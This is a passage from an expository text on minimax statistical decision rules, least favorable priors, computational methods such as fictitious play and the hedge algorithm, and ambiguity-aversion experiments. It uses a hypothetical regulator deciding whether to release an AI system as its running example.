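Multiplying out the numerator gives

*a*² + [*n* − 2*a*(*a* + *b*)]θ + [(*a* + *b*)² − *n*]θ².

The risk is the same in every state if the coefficients of θ and θ² are both zero. The θ² coefficient is zero when *a* + *b* = √*n*, and the θ coefficient is then zero when *a* = √*n*/2, so *b* is also √*n*/2. With the prior Beta(√*n*/2, √*n*/2), the Bayes estimate is (*X* + √*n*/2)/(*n* + √*n*), and its risk is 1/(4(1 + √*n*)²). Because this risk is constant, its maximum equals its average under the prior, so the estimate is minimax and the prior is least favorable.

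The table compares this estimate with the usual one, the sample proportion *X*/*n*, whose risk is θ(1 − θ)/*n*.

| Sample size | Least favorable prior | Minimax estimate | Risk of the minimax estimate | Highest risk of *X*/*n* | Values of θ where the minimax estimate has lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Beta(1, 1), which is uniform | (*X* + 1)/6 | 1/36 ≈ 0.0278 | 1/16 = 0.0625 | About 0.13 to 0.87 |
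| 100 | Beta(5, 5) | (*X* + 5)/110 | 1/484 ≈ 0.0021 | 1/400 = 0.0025 | About 0.29 to 0.71 |

With four observations, the minimax estimate has a worst-case risk less than half that of the sample proportion, and its risk is lower over most of the range of θ. With 100 observations, it cuts the worst-case risk by only about 17%, and its risk is higher whenever θ is far from one half. If two of 100 sampled items are defective, the minimax estimate is 7/110, or 6.4%. When the true proportion is 2%, the minimax estimate's expected squared error is about ten times that of the sample proportion. Few factories would accept that much more error at low defect rates to reduce the error at rates near 50%.

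The least favorable prior also depends on the sample size. It is uniform for four observations, but for 100 it is concentrated around one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.15.

*On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (Guggenberger and Huang, 2025) solves another problem with infinitely many states by finding a least favorable prior. A policymaker must choose between two treatments that each either succeed or fail, and has data only on the second. The loss is *regret*, the difference between the success rate of the better treatment and that of the chosen treatment. (The losses in the release example are already regrets, since one of the two acts has zero loss in each state.) One minimax rule is to choose the second treatment with a probability equal to its success rate in the sample.

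Under the least favorable prior, the first treatment is equally likely to always fail or always succeed, and the second succeeds exactly half the time. The data are useless because the policymaker already knows the success rate of the second treatment. Either choice has a regret of 1/2 with probability 1/2, so every rule has an average regret of 1/4 and is therefore Bayes.

It remains to check that the proposed rule's regret never exceeds 1/4. Let the true success rates be *a* for the first treatment and *b* for the second. On average, the rule chooses the second with probability *b*. If the second is better, the regret is (*b* − *a*)(1 − *b*), and if the first is better, it is (*a* − *b*)*b*. Both are at most *b*(1 − *b*), which is at most 1/4. The minimax regret is 1/4 for any sample size, because data on the second treatment provide no information about the first.

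### Solving finite problems with a linear program

With many rules or states, guessing becomes impractical. If there are finitely many of each, standard software can find an exact answer by solving a *linear program*, which minimizes or maximizes a linear expression subject to linear constraints. The steps for the safety test are as follows.

1. List the rules that do not randomize and their risks in each state, as in the table for the safety test.
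2. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the probabilities of always releasing, always delaying, following the test and doing the opposite. They must be at least zero and add up to one.
3. Introduce a further unknown, *v*, for the worst-case risk, and require each state's risk to be at most *v*: 100*a* + 20*c* + 80*d* ≤ *v* for the dangerous state, and 20*b* + 4*c* + 16*d* ≤ *v* for the safe state.
4. Make *v* as small as possible.

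Every linear program has a partner, called its *dual*, with one unknown for each constraint of the original. Here the dual describes Nature's side of the game. Its unknowns are the probability of danger *p* and a number *u*, which must be no higher than any rule's average risk:

- *u* ≤ 100*p* for always releasing
- *u* ≤ 20(1 − *p*) for always delaying
- *u* ≤ 20*p* + 4(1 − *p*) for following the test
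- *u* ≤ 80*p* + 16(1 − *p*) for doing the opposite.

Maximizing *u* means finding the prior with the highest Bayes risk. The limits for delaying and for following the test cross at *p* = 4/9, where both are 11.11. The other two limits are 44.4 there, so they have no effect.

We can recover the minimax rule from the dual solution. A rule whose average risk under the least favorable prior exceeds *u* cannot belong to the minimax mixture, because it would raise the mixture's average risk above the minimum. So *a* and *d* are zero, and setting the risks in the two states equal gives *c* = 5/9 and *b* = 4/9, with *v* = 11.11. The two programs have the same value, as the duality theorem for linear programs guarantees. For finite games, this equality is the minimax theorem.

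The dual solution also shows how the minimax risk responds to changes in the losses. If every rule's risk in the dangerous state rose by one unit, the minimax risk would rise by 4/9 of a unit, to about 11.56. The same increase in the safe state would raise it by 5/9 of a unit. Each state's least favorable probability therefore measures the marginal effect of added risk in that state on the minimax risk, whether or not it describes how likely the state is.

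Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, note that linear programming gives an exact solution when there are finitely many states. They say the fastest known solver takes time that grows roughly as the total number of rules and states raised to the power 2.055. The number of rules can grow very quickly. With two acts and 20 possible observations, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, nonrandomized rules.

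Choosing different unknowns avoids this growth. Let *x* be the probability of releasing after an alarm and *y* the probability of releasing without one. The risks are 100(0.8*x* + 0.2*y*) in the dangerous state and 20(1 − 0.2*x* − 0.8*y*) in the safe state, and the solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 5/9. This program has one unknown for each observation instead of one for each rule. It still has a constraint for every state, so a continuous range of states requires either a grid of selected states or a different method.

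### Fictitious play

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that two players can approach the solution of a finite game by repeatedly replying to each other's past choices, a procedure economists call *fictitious play*. Here the players are a regulator and Nature.

1. Start with any rule.
2. Find the state in which the regulator's current mixture has its highest risk, and add that state to Nature's record. The highest risk is an upper bound on the minimax risk, since the best mixture does at least as well.
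3. Treat the frequencies in Nature's record as a prior, and find a Bayes rule for it. Its average risk is a lower bound on the minimax risk, since no prior has a Bayes risk above the minimax risk.
4. Add the Bayes rule to the regulator's record, with every entry weighted equally, to form the next mixture. Return to step 2, and stop when the best upper bound and the best lower bound are close enough.

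The next table shows the first nine rounds for the safety test, starting from the rule of following it.

| Round | Share of rounds in which the regulator follows the test | Upper bound | State added | Nature's frequency of danger | Lower bound | Rule to add next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 20.00 | Dangerous | 1/1 | 0.00 | Delay |
| 2 | 1/2 | 12.00 | Safe | 1/2 | 10.00 | Delay |
| 3 | 1/3 | 14.67 | Safe | 1/3 | 9.33 | Follow |
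| 4 | 2/4 | 12.00 | Safe | 1/4 | 8.00 | Follow |
| 5 | 3/5 | 12.00 | Dangerous | 2/5 | 10.40 | Follow |
| 6 | 4/6 | 13.33 | Dangerous | 3/6 | 10.00 | Delay |
| 7 | 4/7 | 11.43 | Dangerous | 4/7 | 8.57 | Delay |
| 8 | 4/8 | 12.00 | Safe | 4/8 | 10.00 | Delay |
| 9 | 4/9 | 12.89 | Safe | 4/9 | 11.11 | Tie |

The bounds do not improve in every round, so one keeps the best of each. After nine rounds the best upper bound is 11.43, from round 7, and the best lower bound is 11.11, from round 9. A regulator who did not know the answer could therefore be sure that following the test with probability 4/7 has a worst case at most 0.32 above the minimum. Anyone can check this by recomputing the two bounds from the mixture and the prior, without rerunning the procedure. If the regulator breaks the tie in round 9 by following the test, the mixture reaches exactly 5/9 in round 18, though such exact results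 are rare in larger problems.

Guggenberger and Huang apply fictitious play to the choice between two treatments when the policymaker has data on both. A state is a pair of success rates, and they use a grid of about a million pairs. The slowest step is searching the whole grid for the state with the highest regret. Finding the Bayes rule is much quicker because they can work it out separately for each possible sample. The regulator can likewise work out the Bayes rule separately for each result of the safety test. At a prior of 1/2, the probability of danger is 80% after an alarm and 20% without one. Both are above the threshold of 1/6, so the Bayes rule is to delay in either case, as in round 2 of the table.

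Guggenberger and Huang use the symmetry of the problem to reduce the number of rules to mix, but with 200 observations on each treatment, about 10^6,081 remain. Their program completed 2,000 rounds in about 24 minutes and found a rule with a maximum regret of 0.0085038. The exact minimum, known from a formula for equal samples, is 0.0085009.

With equal samples, choosing the treatment with more successes is minimax if a fair coin settles ties. The program started from a version that settles most ties by a fixed rule. With five observations on each treatment, that version has a maximum regret of 0.0703. After 150 rounds, fictitious play found a rule with a maximum regret of 0.0543309, close to the exact minimum of 0.0543089. With 200 observations on each, ties are rarer and the starting rule already has a maximum regret of 0.0090, so there was less room for improvement.

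When the samples are unequal and both treatments have some data, nobody has a formula for the minimum, so the bounds are the only evidence of accuracy. For samples of 10 and 20, the bounds were 0.032726 and 0.032727 after 2,000 rounds. For samples of 100 and 200, they were 0.010311 and 0.010402, less than 1% apart.

These bounds apply to the grid, not the full range of success rates. The grid leaves out some of Nature's options, so the minimum computed on it can be slightly too low. With five observations on each treatment, the upper bound after 2,000 rounds was 0.0543086, just below the exact minimum. Guggenberger and Huang prove that this discrepancy vanishes as the grid becomes finer, but they give no formula for its size on a given grid.

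They also found that Robinson's equal weighting of past rounds is slow. Giving later replies more weight than earlier ones brought the result closer to the minimum in the same number of rounds. A bad starting rule made little difference by the end.

### Setting the accuracy in advance

Fictitious play has no useful limit on how many rounds a problem will take, and in some games it converges very slowly. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues use a related method, the *hedge algorithm*, which has such a limit. It applies to a finite menu of *I* rules whose risks all lie between 0 and a known number *M*. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the algorithm returns an *ε-minimax* rule, whose highest risk is at most ε above the lowest possible.

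The algorithm starts by giving all the rules equal weight. In each round, it finds the worst state for the current mixture and multiplies each rule's weight by exp(−ε*r*/*M*²), where *r* is that rule's risk in the worst state. Rules that do badly there lose weight. The final answer is the average of the mixtures from all rounds, and the number of rounds needed is at most

2*M*² ln(*I*)/ε², rounded up.

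For the safety test, *M* is 100 and *I* is 4, so a tolerance of 1 requires up to 27,726 rounds. Fictitious play found the exact answer in 18. The formula covers every problem with the same *M* and *I*, so it can greatly overstate the number of rounds any one of them needs. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues point out that one can stop earlier by computing the upper and lower bounds along the way, as in fictitious play.

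The hedge algorithm also keeps a weight for every rule on the menu, which is impossible for the treatment problem with 10^6,081 rules. One could reverse the roles and keep weights for Nature's states, but Guggenberger and Huang calculate that the formula would then require about 3.4 billion rounds to guarantee the accuracy they reached in 2,000 rounds. The guarantee is most useful for short menus. It also holds for infinitely many states, provided one can find the worst state for any mixture.

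The states that Nature picks along the way form an approximate least favorable prior. Its Bayes risk is within ε of the maximum, but its probabilities can still be inaccurate. In the safety test, every probability of danger between about 38% and 49% has a Bayes risk within 1 of the maximum, while the exact least favorable value is 44%. Getting accurate odds, and not just a good rule, may require a much smaller ε.

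Aradillas Fernández and colleagues apply the method to the choice of a site for a policy experiment in Bangladesh. Lee and colleagues (2021) had run a trial in the district of Gaibandha in which poor rural households with relatives working in Dhaka learned to receive money through a mobile banking service. Households that used the service because of the training were 9.2 percentage points more likely to say that the yearly hunger season was not a problem, with a standard error of 4.5 points. The new question was where to run one such trial to decide whether to introduce the training in 38 other districts.

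The menu has three policies, one for each candidate site: Gaibandha, Noakhali and Pabna. Under each, the policymaker runs the trial at that site and introduces the training in all 38 districts if the estimated effect is not negative. A state specifies the true effect in every district. Infinitely many states are possible, but districts with similar income, household size and other characteristics must have similar effects. The assumed limit on how much effects can differ between districts is just strict enough that a true effect of 9.2 points in Gaibandha rules out a negative effect even in the district least like it. The loss is the average regret over the 38 districts.

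With a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm took 1,734 rounds and about 39 minutes. The resulting lottery gives Pabna a probability of about 0.6, Gaibandha about 0.3 and Noakhali about 0.1. Of the three sites, Pabna is the most similar to most of the 38 districts. If the policymaker cares only about the district most like Pabna, the lottery chooses Pabna almost every time. With the five districts most like Pabna, the probability is about 0.7, because one of the five is closer to Gaibandha.

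Earlier analyses of the same choice each recommended a single site. Gechter and colleagues (2024) favored Noakhali, the site the minimax lottery is least likely to choose, because it gave the best average welfare. Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024) favored Pabna because it minimized the maximum regret among choices without a lottery. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues expect that a policymaker could do better than the lottery by letting the decision in each district depend on how closely that district resembles the trial site, which none of the three policies allows.

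## When the choice cannot be randomized

A policymaker could choose a trial site by lot without much controversy, but a regulator would find it harder to defend releasing an AI system on the roll of a die. If the regulator must choose one act without randomizing, the risk set is a few separate points and not convex, so the separating-line argument does not apply. A minimax choice may then have no supporting prior.

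Suppose the regulator can also order a limited release, which loses 18 whether the system is dangerous or safe.

| Act | Loss if dangerous | Loss if safe | Worst case | Average loss when the probability of danger is *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100*p* |
| Delay | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20(1 − *p*) |
| Limited release | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Limited release has the lowest worst-case loss, so it is minimax among the three plain acts. Neither of the others dominates it, since full release does worse if the system is dangerous and delay does worse if it is safe. But no prior makes it best. It does at least as well as full release on average only if 100*p* ≥ 18, so *p* must be at least 18%. It does at least as well as delay only if 20(1 − *p*) ≥ 18, so *p* can be at most 10%. No probability satisfies both conditions. For every prior, either full release or delay has an average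 loss of at most 16.67, compared with 18 for limited release.

The result depends on how much a limited release loses. If it lost 15 in either state, it would be best at every probability of danger from 15% to 25%. If it lost more than 20, delay would be the minimax act. A limited release is minimax without being best at any probability only when its loss is between 16.67, the lowest worst case the regulator can reach by mixing release and delay, and 20, the lowest the regulator can reach by choosing one of them outright.

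Once lotteries are available, limited release is inadmissible. Releasing with any probability from 10% to 18%, and otherwise delaying, is at least as good in both states and better in at least one. That range includes the minimax lottery's release probability of 1/6.

### Ellsberg's urns and Raiffa's coin

A famous example in economics has the same structure. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices by reasonable people from which, he argued, nobody could infer meaningful probabilities, even approximately. He was challenging the axioms that L. J. Savage published in 1954. A person who satisfies them chooses as if they had a single prior and maximized *expected utility*, the average of a number measuring how good each outcome is. (Minimizing average loss is the same procedure with the sign reversed.)

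In Ellsberg's example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever color they have to bet on. Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities *ambiguity aversion*.

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, use a version that avoids ties. The first urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls. The second holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. A person bets on white, green or yellow and wins a prize if a ball of that color is drawn from its urn. No prior makes white the best bet, because green and yellow would each need a probability of at most 49%, and their probabilities must add up to 100%.

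The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied in 1961 that a coin toss turns the unknown odds into known ones. Suppose the bettor tosses a fair coin and bets on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Whether the ball is green or yellow, the coin picks the right color with probability 50%, so the contents of the urn no longer matter. This is better than the 49% chance from betting on white. The bet on white corresponds to the limited release, and Raiffa's coin corresponds to the regulator's lottery.

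Raiffa's reply works only if the person can choose freely between green and yellow. Ellsberg had pointed out in a footnote that his questions never offered this choice. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, makes the same objection to Raiffa. When someone else has fixed the color, the person cannot choose it by tossing a coin. Similarly, a regulator who may choose only between full and limited release cannot use a lottery that includes delay.

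### Choosing as if one had a prior

Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, generalizes Raiffa's reply. He calls someone who uses Wald's approach to statistical decisions a *Waldian*. A Waldian may have preferences that conflict with expected utility under every prior, but always chooses as if maximizing expected utility under some prior. He notes that this holds even for someone who follows Wald's minimax rule.

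The regulator can have preferences that fit no prior and still make a choice that fits one. Under minimax, the regulator ranks limited release first, delay second and full release last. No prior produces that ranking, because limited release cannot be better than both of the others on average. But if lotteries are allowed, the regulator chooses the minimax lottery, which is a Bayes rule at a prior of 1/6. Someone who saw only the choice could not tell this regulator from one who held that prior and broke the tie with a die.

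*Inferring preferences from choices under uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2012), an earlier version of the article, states two of the assumptions. The person can randomize among the available acts with known probabilities, for example by throwing dice, and evaluates lotteries with known probabilities by their expected utility. The later discussion by Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang adds that the person follows through on the result of the dice. It also limits the claim to *monotone* preferences, meaning the person never chooses an option when another available option is better in every state. Most standard models of ambiguity aversion satisfy this condition, including *maxmin expected utility*, in which a person has a set of priors and judges each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. Minimax is the special case in which the set contains every prior.

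Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022) explain the result in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* using a lemma David Pearce proved in 1984. In a finite game between two players, a strategy is a best reply to some mixture of the opponent's strategies exactly when no mixture of the player's own strategies is better against everything the opponent could do. If the opponent is Nature, its mixture is a prior. So with finitely many states, an option that is not best under any prior must be worse in every state than some lottery over the others. A person with monotone preferences who can use that lottery will not choose the option.

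Kuzmics extends the claim to sets of decisions, which affects how economists can test for ambiguity aversion. Experimenters often ask a subject several questions and pay for one selected at random. Suppose one question offers white or green, another offers white or yellow, and a coin decides which one counts. Answering white both times wins with probability 49%. Answering green to the first and yellow to the second wins with probability 50%, whatever is in the urn, because the experimenter's coin plays the same role as Raiffa's. A subject who dislikes unknown probabilities may therefore avoid white in both questions, if they treat the two answers as a single plan. Kuzmics concludes that experiments of this kind can test at most whether people apply expected utility to known probabilities.

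### Before or after the coin lands

All of this depends on when the regulator considers the worst case. The calculations so far average over the lottery first, separately for each state, and then take the worse state. A regulator could instead imagine the lottery's result, take the worst case of the act it selects, and average those worst cases. If the lottery selects release, the worst case is 100, and if it selects delay, the worst case is 20. Releasing with probability 1/6 then scores

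(1/6) × 100 + (5/6) × 20 = 33.3.

| Option | Worst case before the result | Average worst case after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 20 | 20 |
| Limited release | 18 | 18 |
| Release with probability 1/6, otherwise delay | 16.7 | 33.3 |

On the second calculation, no lottery can help. Whatever the lottery's result, the regulator ends up with a plain act whose worst case is at least 18, so the average of these worst cases is also at least 18. Limited release is again the minimax choice, and it still has no supporting prior.

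Wald's risk function and Raiffa's argument both use the first order. The reason for this order is that a fair coin is independent of the urn, so a person who refuses the toss gives up a better chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Greinecker and Kuzmics accept this reasoning. They exclude several models that allow a person to refuse from their results because they say these models violate monotonicity, lack normative appeal and have played no part in finance.

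Saito considers both orders legitimate. He points out that after the coin lands, the person holds an ordinary bet on green or yellow and faces the same uncertainty as before. He thinks this view makes more sense for someone who believes that the color of the ball is settled only after the toss. His model gives each person a number δ between 0 and 1, measuring how strongly they believe that randomizing removes the uncertainty. An option's value is δ times its value on the first calculation plus 1 − δ times its value on the second. For the regulator, the lottery's score is 33.3 − 16.7δ. This is below the 18 from limited release only if δ is greater than 0.92, so even modest doubt that randomizing removes the uncertainty would rule out the lottery.

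Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, go further and argue that a person may dislike randomizing before the state is settled. Their example is a person who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing. One bet pays $100 if the temperature in Athens is at least 20°C, and another pays the same if the temperature in Beijing is. If the person tosses a coin to choose between the bets, they still end up with a single uncertain bet, so the toss doesn't even out the payoffs, but they now have to think about two cities instead of one. In the model, people can narrow the set of priors they take seriously, but this takes more effort the further they go, and they must use the same set to evaluate both bets. A lottery over the two bets is therefore never better than the more attractive one. Randomizing after the state is settled does even out the payoffs across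 states, and the model allows people to value it for that reason.

Other models that distinguish the two timings differ on whether randomizing in advance helps. Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang proposed one in 2020 in which randomizing in advance is attractive, though no better than randomizing afterwards. According to Saito's summary, Jürgen Eichberger, Simon Grant and David Kelsey showed in 2014 that people who stick to their plans as events unfold do not gain from randomizing.

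Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) object to the usual framework for stating Raiffa's argument, which describes each bet only by the chance of winning in each state. A plain bet on heads gives a 50% chance whichever ball is drawn, and so does a bet that wins on heads with red or tails with black. The framework records these as the same bet, so Raiffa's conclusion is built into the notation, and there is no way to represent someone who doubts it and prefers one bet to the other.

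In the regulator's case, the strength of Saito's reasons for the second order depends on what "dangerous" refers to. If it describes a finished system, the state is settled before the lottery, although nobody knows it yet, and those reasons are weaker than in a bet on tomorrow's weather. If danger depends on what criminals will do with the system next year, the state is settled after the lottery, and those reasons are stronger.

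A regulator who accepts the first order may still be unable to keep to the lottery. If the lottery selects release, a minimax regulator faces a worst case of 100 and could still switch to a limited release with a worst case of 18. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang describe the same problem for Raiffa's coin. An ambiguity-averse person who dislikes the result will want to toss again, and may keep tossing until they give up and bet on white. A regulator who really held a prior of 1/6 would not have this temptation, because release and delay tie at that prior.

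### What people do when offered a coin

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang ran sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2018 and 2020 to test how people respond to Raiffa's argument. Each of 364 subjects made a single bet on the urns with white, green and yellow balls, for a prize of $10, so no one could hedge across questions. For 202 subjects, the options included a coin bet, which the experimenters would carry out by tossing a coin after drawing the balls. The other 162 could choose only among the three colors.

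Some groups first watched short videos on the two orders of evaluation. One video went through each color of ball and explained that the coin bet wins with probability 50% either way. The other went through each side of the coin and explained that neither side gives a known probability of winning. Both ended with a reminder that white wins with probability 49%, and neither recommended a bet. For subjects without the coin option, the videos described an imaginary coin instead.

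| Videos watched | Chose white, no coin option | Chose white, coin option available | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 of 58 (45%) | 20 of 54 (37%) | 14 of 54 (26%) |
| By color of ball | 12 of 44 (27%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| By side of coin | No such group | 18 of 44 (41%) | 18 of 44 (41%) |
| Both | 35 of 60 (58%) | 13 of 56 (23%) | 31 of 56 (55%) |

The videos contained no new information about the prizes or the urns, so they should not have changed the choices of people who already understood the bets. But when the coin was available, watching both videos roughly doubled the share of subjects who chose it, and the overall pattern of choices changed by a statistically significant amount (*p* = 0.007). Many subjects had apparently not understood how the coin could help them, even after reading a full description of the experiment.

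Kuzmics and colleagues also see support for ambiguity aversion as a considered attitude. After both videos, 58% chose white without a coin option, but only 23% did with one. Monotone ambiguity aversion predicts roughly this pattern, since white is dominated only when the coin bet is available. The evidence for this is less secure. The comparison is highly significant (*p* < 0.001), but they chose it after seeing the data. The rise in white choices from 45% to 58% without a coin could easily be chance (*p* = 0.142), and the fall from 37% to 23% with one is borderline (*p* = 0.057).

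The 23% are hard to explain on any theory. The experimenters had told these subjects that the coin would be tossed after the draw, so even models in which timing matters predict that they would prefer the coin to white. In earlier experiments that Kuzmics and colleagues review, few subjects took a coin bet when offered one, and changing the order of the toss and the draw made little difference. Timing may matter for how people should choose, but it doesn't seem to explain their actual choices.

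Random payment seems to matter more. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Kuzmics and colleagues report an experiment in which more than 400 subjects, in five groups, chose between bets with known and unknown odds. About half made an Ellsberg-like choice without randomization, compared with 25% to 29% when a random device selected which decision counted. One would expect this difference if some subjects used the payment procedure as a hedge.

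The data can also contain a hidden chance device. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022) reports a smaller experiment in which 27 subjects planned their bets for each possible result of two practice draws from the green and yellow urn, with the first ball returned before the second draw. The most popular plan, which 13 subjects chose, was to bet on green after two greens, yellow after two yellows, and white after one of each. But green followed by yellow is exactly as likely as yellow followed by green, whatever the urn contains, so subjects could use the order of a mixed pair in place of a fair coin toss. After a mixed pair, betting on the color drawn first wins half the time, which beats white. In total, 18 of the 27 subjects chose a dominated plan.

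A regulator could use a test result in the same way. If the results included a random detail unrelated to danger, a rule that depended on it could have the same risks as a lottery. The rule would look like an ordinary decision based on evidence, but anyone describing it honestly would have to admit that the detail was irrelevant.

A person who tosses a coin to choose may not be hedging. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) find that people also randomize deliberately when they are indifferent or cannot rank the options.

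### Limit orders in place of a coin

In financial markets, people can hedge without randomizing. An investor who knows the price before trading can show ambiguity aversion by staying out of the market. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang used this in 1992 to explain why people may hold no stocks. Greinecker and Kuzmics show that the explanation fails if investors can place *limit orders*, which specify in advance how much to buy or sell at each possible price.

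An asset will be worth either 1 or −1, and an investor can buy or sell at most one unit. The investor cares only about expected profit but puts the probability that it will be worth 1 anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4, so its expected value is between −1/2 and 1/2. A maxmin investor buys at prices below −1/2, sells at prices above 1/2, and does nothing in between, because either trade could have a negative expected profit. An investor with a single prior would buy below one price and sell above that same price.

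Now suppose the investor must give instructions before learning the price, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1 and provides no information about the asset's value. One order copies the cautious behavior and does not trade in the gap, while another buys at every price below zero and sells at every price above it. The second order makes an extra purchase a quarter of the time, at an average price of −1/4, and an extra sale a quarter of the time, at an average price of 1/4. Because the extra purchases and sales are equally likely, the asset's value cancels out of the expected gain. This leaves (1/4) × (1/4) from each side, or 1/8 in total, whether the asset is worth 1 or −1, so the second order dominates the cautious one.

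The random price replaces Raiffa's coin. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that this happens in general, even if the investor is risk-averse and the joint distribution of price and value is unknown. They first show that if an order is not best under any prior, some lottery over orders is better in every state. They then show that some single order is also better in every state. This second step relies on their market setting and doesn't carry over to the regulator, since no single plain act dominates limited release.

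In any standard model with monotone preferences, an ambiguity-averse investor places an order that someone with a single prior and the same attitude to risk might also place. In many models that represent beliefs by a set of priors, that prior lies in the set or is a mixture of its members. The implied odds therefore need not be extreme. An investor who puts the probability of a crash between 1/4 and 3/4 never has to look like someone who is certain of one.

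The result does not apply to investors who decide after seeing the price. At any one price in the gap, doing nothing is consistent with a prior that makes that price exactly fair. But each price requires a different prior, so no single prior covers the whole gap. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, looked for a single prior in an experiment where 154 subjects divided money among three assets at many different known prices. Each asset paid out in a different one of three states. One state had a probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. No subject's choices perfectly fitted expected utility with equal probabilities, and allowing unequal probabilities helped little. Allowing for inconsistencies that wasted up to a tenth of the budget, about 29% of subjects fitted expected utility, while 68% fitted a looser standard that also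 allows for several priors. Ambiguity aversion may account for part of that difference, but people were about as far from expected utility in a matching experiment where they knew all the probabilities.

### Checking a particular decision

Before reading odds into a minimax choice, one can ask three questions about randomization.

1. **Is a chance device available?** A legal duty to give reasons may rule out a lottery, and so may public opinion. Sometimes there is a substitute. Releasing the system to one sixth of its users would have the same risks as the regulator's lottery if both harms and benefits rose in proportion to the number of users. For a dangerous AI system that may be a poor assumption, since a single stolen copy could do most of the damage.
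2. **Would the decision maker abide by the result?** A regulator who would cancel a release that the lottery had selected has not really chosen the lottery. It helps if someone else carries out the draw and the decision takes effect automatically, as with the coin bet in the Santa Barbara experiment or an order placed with a broker.
3. **Could anyone who affects the outcome see the result first?** Attackers might wait to find out whether the system will be released before deciding whether to prepare an attack. If they can make the worst state follow each result, the expected loss from the lottery is 33.3, whatever the regulator thinks about the proper order of evaluation. Publishing only the probability of release does no such harm, since Nature already knew it in the original game.

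If the answers are yes, yes and no, lotteries belong in the comparison and rule out limited release. Otherwise, the regulator should compare only the available acts and check whether each has a supporting prior. With two states, the regulator can find the range of probabilities at which the chosen act does at least as well as each alternative, then see whether those ranges overlap. They do not overlap for limited release, so no prior supports it. Delay still passes the check, and adding limited release to the menu does not change the range of priors that support delay.

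## When there are infinitely many states or losses have no upper limit

The regulator's problem has two states and no loss above 100, so a least favorable prior exists as long as the regulator can randomize. In other problems, an unknown quantity may take any value, or nobody may be able to put an upper limit on the harm a dangerous system could do. A minimax rule can then exist without a least favorable prior. The odds implied by the rule may be undefined, or they may depend on a limit that the analyst chose for convenience.

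### A guessing game with no largest number

Suppose the state can be any positive whole number. The decision maker names a whole number, loses 1 if the state is larger, and loses nothing otherwise. For example, the state could be the height of a flood in meters, and the number named could be the height of a wall that costs nothing to raise.

Naming 11 dominates naming 10 because the two acts have the same loss in every state except 11, where naming 10 loses and naming 11 does not. In the same way, every number is dominated by the next one up, and every lottery over numbers is dominated by the lottery that adds one to each number, so no rule is admissible.

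Minimax does not help either, because every rule is minimax. Whoever moves second has the advantage, as in Wald's game in which the higher number wins. Nature can respond to any lottery with a state so large that the decision maker almost certainly loses, so the worst-case risk of every rule is 1, at least as a limit. The Bayes risk of every prior is 0, again as a limit, because the decision maker can name a number that almost never loses against that prior.

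All priors tie at 0, so all of them are least favorable, but we can't infer anything about minimax rules from this because the minimax theorem fails. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022), in *Statistical Minimax Theorems via Nonstandard Analysis*, make the same point about a game from a 1967 textbook by Thomas Ferguson. Both players name a fraction from the list 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the smaller fraction wins. The trouble arises because the fractions approach 0, which is not on the list, so the set of states is not compact. It does not come from large numbers, since all the states lie between 0 and 1.

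A least favorable prior can exist even when there are infinitely many states. Suppose each meter of wall above the first costs 0.1. No wall is certain to hold, so the cheapest wall, which is one meter high, has the lowest worst-case loss, 1. A prior that makes an 11-meter flood certain also has a Bayes risk of 1, because a wall high enough to stop that flood costs at least 1. That prior is therefore least favorable, and the one-meter wall is a Bayes rule under it.

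### A mean that could be any number

In a more common problem, an instrument gives one reading, *X*, of an unknown quantity θ, with normally distributed errors of variance 1. The state θ can be any number, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. The usual estimate is the reading itself, and its risk is 1 in every state.

To look for a least favorable prior, we can try normal distributions centered at zero with variance *t*. Multiplying the reading by a constant *c* gives an estimate with risk *c*² + (1 − *c*)²θ². The average of θ² under the prior is *t*, so the average risk is *c*² + (1 − *c*)²*t*. This is lowest when *c* = *t*/(1 + *t*), and the lowest value is also *t*/(1 + *t*). No estimate of any other form has a lower average risk, so this estimate is the Bayes rule for the prior.

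| Variance of the prior, *t* | Bayes risk | Probability that θ is between −10 and 10 | Odds that θ is between 0 and 1 rather than between 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Almost 100% | About 3 × 10¹⁸ to 1 |
| 100 | 0.9901 | 68% | 1.57 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 8% | 1.005 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.8% | 1.00005 to 1 |

Every rule's highest risk is at least the Bayes risk of any prior. Since these Bayes risks get arbitrarily close to 1, every rule has a highest risk of at least 1. The reading itself has a highest risk of 1, so it is minimax. Statisticians call such a sequence of priors *least favorable*. *On Predictive Density Estimation for Location Families under Integrated L₂ and L₁ Losses* (2014) uses the same sequence for the related problem of predicting the whole distribution of a future observation.

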